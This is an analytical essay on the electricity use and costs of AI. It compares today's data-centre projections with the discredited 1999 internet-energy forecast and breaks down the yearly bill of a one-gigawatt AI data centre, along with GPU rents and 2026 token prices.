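With typical values, a day of human work takes 10 million tokens at $1 per million. Multiplying that $10 by 60% and then by 11% leaves 66 cents for electricity, which buys 11 kWh at 6 cents per kWh. The model draws every value at random from a wide range, and the high draws pull the average up to around 20 kWh. At that average, doing the work of a billion people would need about 5,000 TWh a year, some 15% of the world's electricity. Matching the entire human workforce would take about 20,000 TWh a year, compared with the 32,000 TWh the world uses now.

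The first version gave far higher results because it assumed 140 million tokens per workday at $5 per million, or $700 a day. A reader then pointed the author to SemiAnalysis's records of real agent work, in which eight hours of an analyst's work cost roughly $7 to $30 in tokens. The author cut the token count by a factor of 14 and the price by a factor of 5, which together lower the energy estimate 70-fold. With the original values, a billion workers' worth of AI labour would have needed about six times the world's electricity. The author moved from scenarios in which AI did around 3% of the world's work to scenarios in which it did around 50%.

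The revised estimate may still be too high. At Hausfather's 53 Wh per million tokens, 10 million tokens use 0.53 kWh, about a twentieth of the model's 11 kWh. The two differ because the model assumes that electricity accounts for nearly 7% of the price of tokens, whereas it accounted for about half a percent of the list price of Hausfather's tokens. Anthropic's reported capacity gives some reason to prefer the lower share. If the company spent 7% of $10 billion in revenue on electricity for inference, inference alone would use about 1.26 gigawatts. Couch reports that its total capacity, which also had to cover training, was more than 1 gigawatt.

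At Hausfather's rate of energy use per token, a billion workers' worth of AI labour would need about 130 TWh a year, two thirds of what American data centres used in 2024. This assumes that 10 million tokens are enough for a day's work. The SemiAnalysis examples involved jobs such as building spreadsheets and charts, which are easy to divide into steps and check. Research or management might take many more tokens, and people may use agents for work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Hausfather used 57 million tokens a day while doing his own job. If a billion people used agents as heavily, the agents would need about 1,100 TWh a year, an average of roughly 125 gigawatts.

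## The 1999 forecast for the internet, and what earlier computing used

People who doubt large projections of AI's electricity use often point out that experts once made similar predictions about the internet. In the best-known one, published in *Forbes* in May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote that the digital economy would probably use half of America's electricity within ten years. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article and the dispute that followed.

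### How Huber and Mills reached half the grid

Huber and Mills started with the desktop computer, writing that a typical PC and its peripherals needed about 1,000 watts and that the average user spent 12 hours a week online. From these figures they estimated that a PC used about 1,000 kWh a year. Twelve hours a week at 1,000 watts comes to 624 kWh a year, though they added that businesses probably used their computers more.

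The 1999 forecast also included the equipment behind the PC. For every device on a desk, it counted two or three more in the network, and it put the power used by the computers behind a site like Amazon at about a megawatt. It estimated that at least 100 million devices on the internet used 290 TWh a year, or 8% of American electricity. That is 2,900 kWh per device, so most of the total had to come from equipment that users never saw. Including computers and chips outside the network raised the share to 13%.

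The article doesn't calculate how computing's share of electricity use would rise from 13% to half. Huber and Mills argued that demand for computing was growing faster than efficiency, and that web traffic was doubling every three months. They also wrote that total electricity use was growing by about 3% a year. At that rate, it would have been 34% higher after ten years. For computing to take half of that total, its use would have had to grow fivefold while all other use fell by 23%, and they gave no reason to expect such a fall.

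### The rebuttal

Mills had published the detailed figures in a report for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal group, the Western Fuels Association. Jonathan Koomey and four colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government laboratory in California, checked them line by line for the US Environmental Protection Agency. They cut the estimated total from 295 TWh to 36 TWh, or from 8% of American electricity to about 1% (Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues, 1999, *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*).

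| Equipment | Mills | Koomey and colleagues | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 TWh | 5.5 TWh | 19 kW each, not 250 |
| Computers hosting other websites | 52 TWh | 2.1 TWh | Several sites share a server |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 TWh | 4.8 TWh | Energy per minute of calls |
| Office PCs | 44 TWh | 7.2 TWh | 200 watts, not 1,000 |
| Home PCs | 31 TWh | 5.0 TWh | 200 watts and fewer hours |
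| Routers | 24 TWh | 5.2 TWh | Lower power per router |
| Manufacturing the equipment | 29 TWh | 6.0 TWh | 300 kWh per PC at most |

The mainframe figure was the largest error. Mills had assumed 125 kilowatts for each machine and another 125 for cooling. Berkeley's new supercomputer, one of the most powerful in the world, drew 150 kilowatts. The IBM mainframe that Mills had cited as typical had a maximum rating of 6.4 kilowatts, and Koomey and colleagues estimated that it drew half of that in practice. They quadrupled their estimate to allow for peripherals and added 50% for cooling, which brought the total to 19 kilowatts.

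They had direct measurements for PCs. A fast computer of the time averaged 40 watts and a 17-inch monitor drew about 90, so their allowance of 200 watts was generous.

Mills defended the 1,000 watts by saying that many people left their computers on for at least 50 hours a week. Fifty hours at 240 watts does use the same energy as 12 hours at 1,000 watts, but this counts time spent writing letters or doing accounts as internet use. Koomey and colleagues thought it was impossible to separate internet use properly from other computer use, and recommended counting all office equipment instead.

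Koomey's group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2001) estimated that American office equipment used 71 TWh in 1999, including 14 TWh for desktop computers. Office equipment, telecommunications, networks and equipment manufacturing together used about 3% of the country's electricity, according to Koomey (2000) in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*. Huber and Mills had estimated 13%. A later study by the consultancy Arthur D. Little supported the lower estimates, as Koomey notes in *Wild claims about electricity used by computers that just won't die*.

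National statistics also suggested that the 8% figure was too high. Koomey quotes the head of the government's energy statistics agency, who told Congress that electricity sales had grown by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 and by 2.1% a year since then. If the internet had gone from almost nothing to 8% of demand in a few years, growth should have sped up. This is weaker evidence than the measurements, because growth in other uses might have slowed at the same time.

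The claim spread faster than its correction. Five investment banks repeated the Huber and Mills figures in 2000, and *USA Today* had to correct a story in which computers used 13% of the nation's power. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, blames such claims for hundreds of unneeded power plants, whose investors lost money. Deregulation and cheap natural gas also encouraged their construction, so the forecast was probably only one cause.

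### Why data centres' use stayed nearly flat

The 1999 memo corrected the estimate of current use and did not assess future growth. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025) reports that data centres' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, both in the United States and worldwide. Growth then slowed, and there was very little from 2010 to 2018.

*Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) is the standard source for that flat period. It estimates that the world's data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of 6%. Over the same years, the number of compute instances (programs that each run as if they had a server to themselves) grew 6.5-fold. Energy per instance therefore fell by about 20% a year, which nearly offset the growth in instances.

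Part of the saving came from better chips. Koomey's law describes how many computations a computer can do per kilowatt-hour at full output. That number doubled about every 1.6 years until 2000, because smaller transistors need less energy to switch. Since then it has doubled about every 2.6 years. Over a decade, the old rate gives a 76-fold gain and the new rate a 14-fold gain.

Koomey's law describes a computer working at full output, but most servers in the 2000s were nearly idle. Virtualisation, which lets one physical server run several virtual ones, eliminated much of this waste. If a server draws 100 watts when idle and 200 at full load, five such servers, each 10% busy, draw 550 watts in total. One server doing all their work is 50% busy and draws 150 watts. Masanet and colleagues found that the average server hosted five times as many instances in 2018 as in 2010.

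Cooling improved too, mainly because companies moved their computing from small server rooms to large cloud data centres. Moving computers from a server room with a PUE of 2 to a building with a PUE of 1.1 cuts their total energy use, including cooling, by 45%.

Operators can make these last two savings only once. A PUE cannot fall below 1, and a server that is already busy has no room for more virtual servers. In 2020, Masanet and colleagues thought the remaining potential for savings was enough to offset the energy used by one more doubling of computing, but they did not expect the savings to last indefinitely.

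### Barroso's warning about the cost of power

Luiz André Barroso, an engineer at Google, warned in *The Price of Performance* (2005) that electricity could eventually cost more than the servers. He took a $3,000 server that drew 200 watts, doubled the wattage to cover cooling and power losses, and assumed a price of 9 cents per kWh. Over four years, the electricity would cost about $1,260, or 42% of the server's price.

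Google's newer servers were faster but did no more work per watt. If that continued, a server with four times the performance would draw four times the power. Its electricity would cost about $5,000, more than the server itself if the price stayed at $3,000.

The condition in Barroso's warning did not hold, because later servers did far more work for each watt. Chip makers no longer pursued speed however much power it took, and they put several simpler processors on each chip, as he had recommended. Google also built more efficient power supplies and cooling. At a PUE of 1.09, Google's recent average, electricity for his original server would have cost about $690, or 23% of its price.

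AI hardware has moved further from the outcome Barroso feared because it costs more per watt. His server cost $15 for each watt it drew, while an Nvidia H100, at around $30,000 and 700 watts, costs about $43. The more a company pays for each watt of hardware, the smaller electricity's share of its total cost, even if the hardware uses a lot of electricity.

### Earlier technologies compared

ENIAC, which the US Army unveiled in 1946, was one of the first electronic computers. It drew about 150 kilowatts and did 5,000 additions a second, so each addition took 30 joules. Epoch AI assumes about 100 trillion calculations for a chatbot answer. ENIAC would have needed over 600 years and 0.8 TWh to do that many additions.

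An H100 at full speed uses less than a trillionth of a joule per calculation. The comparison with ENIAC is rough, because the H100's calculations are simpler than ENIAC's ten-digit additions, but it suggests that energy efficiency doubled every 1.7 years over 76 years, close to the original rate of Koomey's law. Specialised AI chips seem to have made up for some of the slower improvement in ordinary processors.

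| Use | Date | Energy | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, one hour | 1946 | 150,000 Wh | The whole machine |
| Desktop PC, one hour | 1999 | 150 Wh | Computer and monitor in active use |
| Google search | 2009 | 0.3 Wh | Google's computers, including work on the search index |
| Video streaming, one hour | 2019 | 77 Wh | Viewer's device, networks and data centres |
| Mining one new bitcoin | 2024 | 840 million Wh | Mining worldwide |
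| Gemini text prompt, median | 2025 | 0.24 Wh | Google's data centre, without training |

The PC figure comes from a letter to *Forbes* by Berkeley researchers and others, which Mills and Lovins reprint. The search figure comes from a Google blog post. George Kamiya, then an analyst at the IEA, estimated the energy used by streaming in *The Carbon Footprint of Streaming Video* (2020).

The choice of what to count matters most for streaming. If the viewer's device is included, an hour of video uses as much energy as 320 Gemini prompts. Kamiya found that the device accounted for 72% of that energy and data centres for only 5%. Google counts only the data centre for its prompts, and on that basis an hour of video uses about 4 Wh, or as much as 16 prompts.

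A text prompt uses about as much energy as a web search did in 2009, but agents use more. Hausfather's average prompt to a coding agent used an estimated 150 Wh, as much as an hour of work on a 1999 desktop PC.

### Why electricity dominates the cost of Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners compete to guess a number that satisfies the network's rule. About every ten minutes, one of them succeeds and receives new coins and fees from users. The guesses have no other use, and one miner's correct guess is worth as much as another's. Miners therefore compete on the cost of each guess, which depends mainly on electricity.

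Running more mining machines does not produce more coins overall, because when miners guess faster, the network makes the puzzle harder so that a solution still takes about ten minutes. If mining is profitable, more people join until competition removes most of the profit. A more efficient machine gives its owner an advantage for a while, but once everyone has it, the puzzle becomes harder and the saving disappears.

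The *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2025) estimates that Bitcoin mining uses 138 TWh of electricity a year. The miners it surveyed typically paid 4.5 cents per kWh, and electricity made up over 80% of their cash running costs. At the current reward, the network issues about 164,000 bitcoins a year, so each takes around 840,000 kWh, which costs about $38,000 at that price.

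These running costs exclude the purchase of machines, but mining machines cost only about a dollar per watt of power they draw. At the miners' electricity price, drawing one watt for a year costs 39 cents, so after about three years a machine's electricity has cost more than the machine did. At the same price, an H100's electricity would take over a century to exceed its purchase price.

A cryptocurrency miner can move to wherever power is cheapest and switch off when the price rises. An AI company has much less reason to do either, because its expensive chips would sit unused and its customers pay for answers that differ in quality from its competitors'.

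### How much data centres use now

Data centres' electricity use, once flat, is now rising. The IEA estimates that they used 485 TWh worldwide in 2025, up 17% in a year and more than twice Masanet and colleagues' figure for 2018. That is still less than 2% of the world's electricity. In April 2026 the agency projected 950 TWh for 2030, or around 3%. Its November update, covered in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), raised that projection slightly to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

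Estimates of AI's share are much less certain. Lovins puts it at about a quarter of data centres' use in one place and 11% of the global total in another. The IEA's growth rates provide an upper limit. Data centres' total use grew by about 70 TWh in 2025, while use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. If AI-focused sites accounted for all of the growth, their use rose from 141 TWh to 211 TWh, or 44% of the total. If use at other data centres also grew, the share was lower.

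In the November projection, AI facilities account for three quarters of the growth through 2030, or about 390 TWh. In the April report, their use is projected to triple. Together, these figures imply that they used about 190 TWh in 2025, or 40% of the total, but this estimate is rough because it combines two different projections. AI-focused sites also do some other work, and ordinary data centres run some AI.

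In the latest US government report, Smith and colleagues project faster growth. Their central estimate is that American data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, up from 4.7% in 2024. The full range, which excludes cryptocurrency mining, is 521 to 843 TWh, or 9.5% to 15.3%. The central estimate falls to 578 TWh if shipments of AI chips are 15% lower. It rises to 782 TWh if servers answering users' requests are busier and draw more power when idle. How operators use their chips may therefore affect electricity use more than how many they buy.

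The American and global projections are hard to reconcile. American data centres used a little under half of the world total in 2024. If they reach 649 TWh in 2030 and the world reaches only 950, their share will rise to over two thirds, and use in all other countries combined will grow by less than 80 TWh in six years. This seems unlikely, so the American estimate is probably too high or the global one too low. Smith and colleagues work from expected shipments of equipment and do not model whether the grid can supply it, while the IEA expects shortages of grid connections and chips to slow growth. This difference in method could explain much of the gap.

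### The rebound effect

When efficiency makes a service cheaper, people tend to use more of it, which can cancel part of the energy saving. This is the rebound effect. If the extra use raises total energy use, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

Koomey, Schmidt and Das reject the idea that more efficient computing always increases energy use. They argue that energy is only one of the costs of computing, and that people adopt a new technology mainly because its benefits exceed its total cost. Electricity came to only about half a percent of the list price of Hausfather's tokens, so halving the energy per token would not lead anyone to use twice as much AI.

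But improvements that save energy usually save chip time as well, and chips cost much more than energy. A smaller model that gives an equally good answer needs less of both. The saving can lower prices enough to attract many more users or make new uses, such as agents, affordable. The same improvement can therefore increase both energy efficiency and use, though lower electricity costs contribute little to the growth in use.

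Rebound can also happen even if prices don't fall. An operator with a fixed grid connection and customers waiting will use any power it saves to serve more customers, so the site's electricity use stays the same.

AI use has grown faster than efficiency, according to IEA figures. Energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, and the main model providers reported that their active users had tripled over the past year. If each user had kept doing the same tasks, total energy use should have fallen by around 70%. Instead, electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. Training accounts for some of the difference, and the rest probably comes from people using AI more often and for more demanding tasks.

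The balance between growth in computing and gains in efficiency could still change. More data traffic does not have to mean more energy use, because the result depends on how fast efficiency improves (Koomey, 2021). In the 2010s, computing grew by about 26% a year and efficiency nearly kept up. If AI chips keep gaining 40% a year in computation per watt and AI-focused data centres triple their energy use by 2030, they could do 16 times as much computation. Slower growth in demand would quickly lower the projected energy use.

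### Are today's forecasts repeating 1999?

Lovins, who argued with Mills in 1999, expects many proposed data centres never to open and warns of hundreds of billions of dollars in unnecessary building. By February 2025, the Texas grid operator had received requests to connect 99 gigawatts of new load, including 41 gigawatts for data centres. The total exceeded the grid's record peak demand of 85.5 gigawatts.

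Such requests are a poor guide to future demand. Developers approach several utilities about the same project before choosing a site, so Koomey, Schmidt and Das warn that adding up proposals can count one data centre several times. They also compared past forecasts with results for utilities and grid operators covering about three quarters of American generation, and found that forecasts made since 2009 were usually too high. Utilities have a financial interest in high forecasts, since regulators let them earn a return on what they build.

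The critics have interests and preferences too. Nvidia paid for the report by Koomey, Schmidt and Das, and a chip maker benefits if people worry less about the energy its products use. Lovins has argued for efficiency and against large power stations since the 1970s. None of this makes their evidence wrong. Measurements of real computers, not the coal funding, showed that Mills's numbers were wrong.

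Forecasts of growth now have more support from measurements. In 1999, Huber and Mills overestimated energy use at the time by a factor of four to eight, whereas the government's estimate for 2024 starts from records of equipment shipped. Smith and colleagues revised the figures for recent years slightly downwards, partly because companies had shipped fewer GPUs than earlier data showed, but this correction was much smaller than the errors of 1999.

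National electricity demand has also begun to rise, whereas its growth did not speed up when the web took off. IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that American demand will grow by close to 2% a year to 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade, with data centres a major cause, though not the only one. Smith and colleagues project that data centres will account for a third of the growth between 2024 and 2030.

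Some sceptical estimates are already outdated. In February 2025, Koomey, Schmidt and Das used a projection of about 8% of American electricity in 2030 as an extremely high case. Sixteen months later, the government's lowest scenario was 9.5% and its central estimate was 11.8%. The two sources use different forecasts of total demand, but the central estimate is well above what the sceptics had treated as an upper limit.

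The savings that kept energy use flat in the 2010s would also be harder to repeat. Large AI data centres already have efficient cooling, and training already keeps their chips busy. Koomey, Schmidt and Das see great potential in better software, and cite a matrix multiplication that ran 60,000 times as efficiently after improvements. But that example started from a simple program in a slow language, and AI companies already use highly tuned code for matrix multiplication. Better models are a more promising source of savings, as Google's 33-fold reduction suggests.

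A forecast for 2030 could still prove too high if demand for AI disappoints. The IEA reports that the largest technology companies spent over $400 billion in 2025, were expected to spend 75% more in 2026, and increasingly depend on outside investors. If revenue falls short, they could cancel data centres included in today's projections. Telecommunications companies had a similar problem after 2000. Internet traffic kept growing, but they had laid far more cable than anyone needed.

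Data centres' electricity use seems likely to grow substantially by 2030, but how much is very uncertain. Even in the highest government scenario, data centres use 15.3% of American electricity in 2030, less than a third of the share that Huber and Mills expected the digital economy to use by 2009.

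## The yearly bill of a one-gigawatt AI data centre

A company that builds an AI data centre spends most of the money before the site answers any requests. Epoch AI has modelled the yearly cost of a typical large site that belongs to a big American cloud company, takes all its power from the grid and holds one gigawatt of computing equipment. Its servers are Nvidia GB200 NVL72 systems, which are cabinets of 72 GPUs each. Epoch AI estimates that the site costs $8.5 billion a year, with electricity making up about 7%.

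The electricity bill takes two multiplications:

1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours = 7,090 GWh

7,090 GWh × 8.34 cents per kWh = $591 million

The 1.14 is the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), and 0.71 is its average draw as a share of capacity. The price is the average that industrial customers paid in 2024, with each state weighted by its number of data centre projects. One such site would use almost 4% of the electricity that all American data centres used in 2024.

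### Turning a purchase into a yearly cost

The rest of the bill is mostly equipment that the company buys once and uses for years. To compare it with electricity, Epoch AI converts each purchase into an annualised cost, the equal yearly payment that would repay the price with interest over the equipment's life:

yearly cost = purchase price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here r is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders expect, and n is the life in years. The multiplier on the purchase price is called the capital recovery factor. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and network equipment and 0.13 for the building. At a return of 8%, for example, these factors correspond to lives of a little over five years and about twelve years. A $30,000 server component would add $7,200 to each year's bill. Land doesn't wear out, so the model includes only the return the company could have earned by investing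 the money elsewhere.

Servers make up 60% of the total, according to theCUBE Research's discussion of the model, *The Fifth Pillar with a Hard Hat*. Other Epoch AI figures can be used to estimate how the rest is split. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The gigawatt in the cost model also powers the network, so it supports fewer servers. Dividing by 1.14, Epoch AI's ratio of all computing equipment to servers (which matches the PUE only by coincidence), gives about $26 billion for computing hardware and $12 billion for everything else.

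| Part of the bill | Yearly cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $5.1 billion | 60% |
| Network equipment | about $1.2 billion | about 14% |
| Building, with its cooling and electrical equipment | about $1.6 billion | about 19% |
| Electricity | $0.59 billion | 7% |

These four already add up to $8.5 billion, which leaves nothing for maintenance, staff, property tax and water, so the figures for the network and building must be somewhat too high. But the hardware cost looks about right. According to figures theCUBE Research cites, a GB200 cabinet costs about $3.9 million and draws 132 kilowatts, which is $30 per watt, compared with $26 here.

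### Changing the assumptions

| Assumption | Electricity | Total | Energy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's model | $0.59 billion | $8.5 billion | 7% |
| Electricity at double the price | $1.18 billion | $9.1 billion | 13% |
| Computing equipment lasts three years | $0.59 billion | $13 billion | 5% |
| Computing equipment lasts seven years | $0.59 billion | $7 billion | 8% |
| Servers at half the price | $0.59 billion | $6.0 billion | 10% |
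| Equipment at full power all year | $0.83 billion | $8.7 billion | 10% |
| On-site gas power | $0.72–0.76 billion | $8.6–8.7 billion | 8–9% |

Epoch AI calculated the totals for three and seven years, and the other changes follow from the figures above. Doubling the price of electricity adds $0.6 billion to the yearly bill. Replacing the servers every three years instead of every seven adds $6 billion. For a company planning a site, a wrong guess about how long its chips will stay useful therefore matters much more than a wrong guess about the price of power.

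An outside estimate of the electricity bill is higher but compatible. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an estimate of $1.3 billion a year, at 15 cents per kWh, from analysts at the investment firm Bernstein. That corresponds to drawing a full gigawatt all year. At the same price, Epoch AI's assumptions about average draw and cooling give $1.06 billion, or 12% of the total yearly bill.

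theCUBE Research cites an estimate by the Dutch bank Rabobank that electricity from an on-site gas plant costs 10.1 to 10.7 cents per kWh in its fifth year, compared with 8.6 cents from the grid. theCUBE Research also says that such a plant adds 5% to 17% to a project's capital cost. That range is based on construction costs that start at $17.6 million per megawatt, less than half of what Epoch AI's figures imply when the computers are included. A plant costing $1.0 to $2.9 billion would add only 3% to 8% to the full $38 billion. Adding the plant's cost to Rabobank's price per kWh would probably count some of it twice, because the price of electricity from an on-site plant normally includes the cost of building it.

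### What determines energy's share

Per watt of computing equipment, the model reduces to:

energy's share = E ÷ (E + C)

E = PUE × utilisation × 8.76 × price per kWh

E is the cost of a year's electricity for one watt of equipment, which is 59 cents in the base case. One watt uses 8.76 kilowatt-hours in a year. C is the rest of the yearly bill per watt, $7.91. A 10% rise in the price of electricity raises energy's share of the bill from 7.0% to 7.6%, and a 10% fall in C raises it to 7.7%.

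PUE and utilisation cannot change the result by much. Perfect cooling would cut E by 12%, and the equipment cannot run above full power. The price of electricity and the cost of hardware per watt matter most, because each can change severalfold. Hardware cost has changed more in the past than the price of electricity. An H100 costs nearly three times as much per watt as Barroso's Google server of 2005.

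Electricity would make up half of the bill only if it cost about $1.12 per kWh, more than 13 times the price Epoch AI uses, because the site's other costs come to about $1.12 for each kilowatt-hour it needs. A finished site still incurs those costs when it cannot get enough power, so each missing kilowatt-hour wastes about $1.12 of other spending.

The formula does not include the efficiency of the chips. If a chip does twice as much computation per joule and costs the same per watt, it halves both the electricity cost and the hardware cost of an answer, so energy's share of the cost stays the same.

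### The case against the 7% figure

TheCUBE Research accepts Epoch AI's arithmetic but calls it "a trap". Electricity's share of the total is small mainly because the total includes the purchase of the GPUs. Once a company has bought them, it can avoid only the cost of running them, and electricity is a much larger share of that cost.

Electricity's share of a data centre's costs is uncertain because no big cloud company publishes audited figures. TheCUBE Research relies on a model by David Leitch of ITK Research, in which electricity makes up about 30% of a site's cash running costs at moderate utilisation and 59% to 85% at large, busy sites, depending on the local electricity price. Leitch estimates that energy accounts for about 9% of the four-year cost of owning a Meta cluster of 24,576 H100s, but 32% of its running costs.

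A company deciding whether to build should consider electricity's share of total costs, which is roughly 7%. Epoch AI thinks that a 10% to 20% rise in total costs could lead companies to cancel some planned data centres, but in its cost model electricity alone would cause such a rise only at 20 to 32 cents per kWh. Running costs matter more when deciding whether to keep an existing site open, because they determine the lowest price worth charging. In a downturn, a company might cut its prices well below the full cost of the site, since some income is better than none, but it gains nothing from answering requests for less than the cost of the electricity they use.

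TheCUBE Research's second objection is that the owner decides when to replace a chip but does not control the price of power. The average price for American industrial customers rose 5.1% in the year to May 2026, to 8.71 cents per kWh. A 10- to 20-year power contract can remove much of this risk, and theCUBE Research recommends that most companies sign one rather than build their own power plant.

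### What an H100 earns and what its power costs

Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, has rented for far more than the cost of its electricity, which sets a floor on the price. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) cites an estimate of $20.7 million a year for the energy of 20,000 H100s, or about $1,000 per chip, which is 12 cents an hour. The chip rented for roughly $2 an hour at the time, which brings in over $15,000 a year.

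Rents have since risen, reaching $3.28 on 7 September 2026, up 22% in a month, according to data from the trading platform Ornn reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newer chips had turned back to the H100. In mid-October, two measures of the rent differed by almost 30%, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). One records completed rentals at smaller cloud companies, and the other is the median of advertised prices, which customers may never pay. The figure for 28 November comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

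| H100 rent in 2026 | Per hour | Per year, if always rented | Electricity as a share of rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | $2.00 | $17,500 | 6% |
| 7 September | $3.28 | $28,700 | 4% |
| Mid-October, completed rentals | $2.74 | $24,000 | 4% |
| Mid-October, advertised median | $3.53 | $30,900 | 3% |
| 28 November | $2.95 | $25,800 | 4% |

The table measures rent in different ways, so it is a poor guide to month-by-month changes, but electricity is a small part of the rent by every measure. An H100, including its share of the server and building, draws about 1.4 kilowatts on average. Rent of $2.95 an hour would cover that electricity even at $2 per kWh, around 25 times the usual price.

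### When an owner retires a chip

An owner has reason to switch a chip off for good when its rent no longer covers its running costs. If electricity makes up 30% to 85% of those costs, as in Leitch's model, an H100 costs 14 to 39 cents an hour to run. Rent would have to fall 87% to 95% from its November level to match that running cost.

Newer chips will eventually cause such a fall. When there is no shortage, an old chip earns only what the same work would cost on a new one. Computation per dollar improves by about 30% a year, so the old chip's rent would fall by nearly a quarter each year while its electricity bill stayed the same. If electricity starts at 7% of the rent, it would equal the whole rent after about ten years, or after eight if power cost twice as much. Other running costs would make the chip unprofitable sooner. If electricity is 30% of running costs, the chip would stop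 covering them after five to six years, and maintenance and staff would contribute more to its retirement than the price of power.

The investor Michael Burry has accused large technology companies of making their profits look bigger by assuming that their chips will last longer than they really will. The H100 was four years old in September 2026, and the price of renting one was rising. This is good evidence against a three-year life and the $13 billion yearly bill based on it. It is weaker evidence for a seven-year life, because the price rose due to a shortage of newer chips, and that shortage may not last.

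The owner of a site that cannot get more power has a reason to replace chips much sooner. On 28 November, a B200 rented for $9.52 an hour. It draws up to 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for an H100, so its rent per watt was 2.3 times as high, or about $83 a year instead of $37. New computing equipment costs around $11 a year per watt of GPU, based on the same Epoch AI figures as before. At these rents, an owner who could buy B200s would do well to replace working H100s with them, and the electricity bill would have little effect on that decision.

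The removed chips can be resold instead of scrapped. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports the opening of a resale market in July. A buyer with spare power could run the chips profitably for years.

### From the cost of a chip to the price of a token

At full capacity, Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site would hold roughly 480,000 GPUs, after allowing for the power the network needs. The $8.5 billion yearly bill works out to about $2 per GPU for each hour of the year, including 14 cents for electricity. The B200, a chip of the same generation, rents for nearly five times that $2.

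Some of the gap between rent and cost covers hours when nobody rents the chip, and some comes from the higher costs of smaller cloud companies. Most of it is probably due to scarcity. When customers want more chips than anyone can supply, the rent depends on what they will pay. Electricity is 7% of the cost but only 1.5% of the rent.

A developer has to recover more than the cost of answering requests. Inference made up only about a third of OpenAI's projected computing spending in 2024. If a developer paid market rents and had the same split, electricity for answering requests would be about half a percent of its computing costs. That is close to electricity's share of the list price of Hausfather's agent tokens, but partly by coincidence, because large developers presumably pay less than market rents under long contracts, and their prices also have to cover salaries and, if possible, a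 profit.

The shortage may be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers in recent weeks, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that AI startups have been quietly trying to rent out servers. This conflicts with the late-November figures, in which three of the four Nvidia chips became more expensive in a week and only the B300 became cheaper. Brokers may be seeing a change that does not yet show in the indexes, or the surplus may be limited to certain sellers.

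### Token prices in 2026

In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) reports that token prices fell during the year while GPU rents rose, and attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. No single index covers the market, but all the available ones fell.

| Source of prices | Period in 2026 | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
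| OpenRouter | Early January to late November | $0.88 to $0.14 (down 84%) |
| Silicon Data | Late May to October | $2.07 to under $1 (down 54%) |
| Ramp | Late February to October | $1.22 to about $0.63 (down 48%) |
| Vercel | August alone | Down 23% |

OpenRouter is a platform that gives developers access to models from many companies. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* blends the prices of leading closed models and open ones. Ramp, which manages companies' spending, records what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) includes both series. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) gives the figure from Vercel, another platform for developers.

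Few models became cheaper from one month to the next. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) recorded the list prices of 374 paid models every day and found that 83% stayed the same all month. Among the rest, there were 129 cuts and 123 rises. Yet the average price of a token fell by 39% between October and November, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). The average fell mostly because customers bought a larger share of cheaper tokens.

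凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) gives OpenRouter's own breakdown of the 84% fall. Reuse of cached input accounts for 33% of it, the move to open models for 28% and a larger share of input tokens for 16%. New models launched at lower prices account for only about 3%.

Agents account for much of this. In OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), accounts that behave like agents sent 79% of the platform's tokens in November, up from 19% in December 2025. An average uncached input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much. In a chat where 80% of the tokens are new input and 20% are output, the average token therefore costs about 12 times as much as a cached token. With the mix in Hausfather's logs, where 96% of tokens were cache reads, it costs 1.4 times as much. The average price per token falls almost ninefold with no change in list prices,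 and the bill for the task may well have gone up.

The prices paid by agents and people have diverged accordingly. In early January, agents on OpenRouter paid $1.00 per million tokens and people paid $0.82. By the second week of November, agents paid $0.12 and people paid $0.41. For someone typing questions into a chat window, a fall of 50% describes the year better than one of 84%.

### How much of the fall electricity explains

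Electricity accounts for almost none of the 74-cent fall in the price of a million tokens. American industrial electricity prices were rising, so cheaper power cannot have been the cause. Using less electricity could not have saved much either. If electricity had made up 7% of the January price of $0.88, eliminating it completely would have saved 6 cents. If it had made up half a percent, the saving would have been less than half a cent. Caching does save energy, but it lowers the price mainly by freeing the chip for other work.

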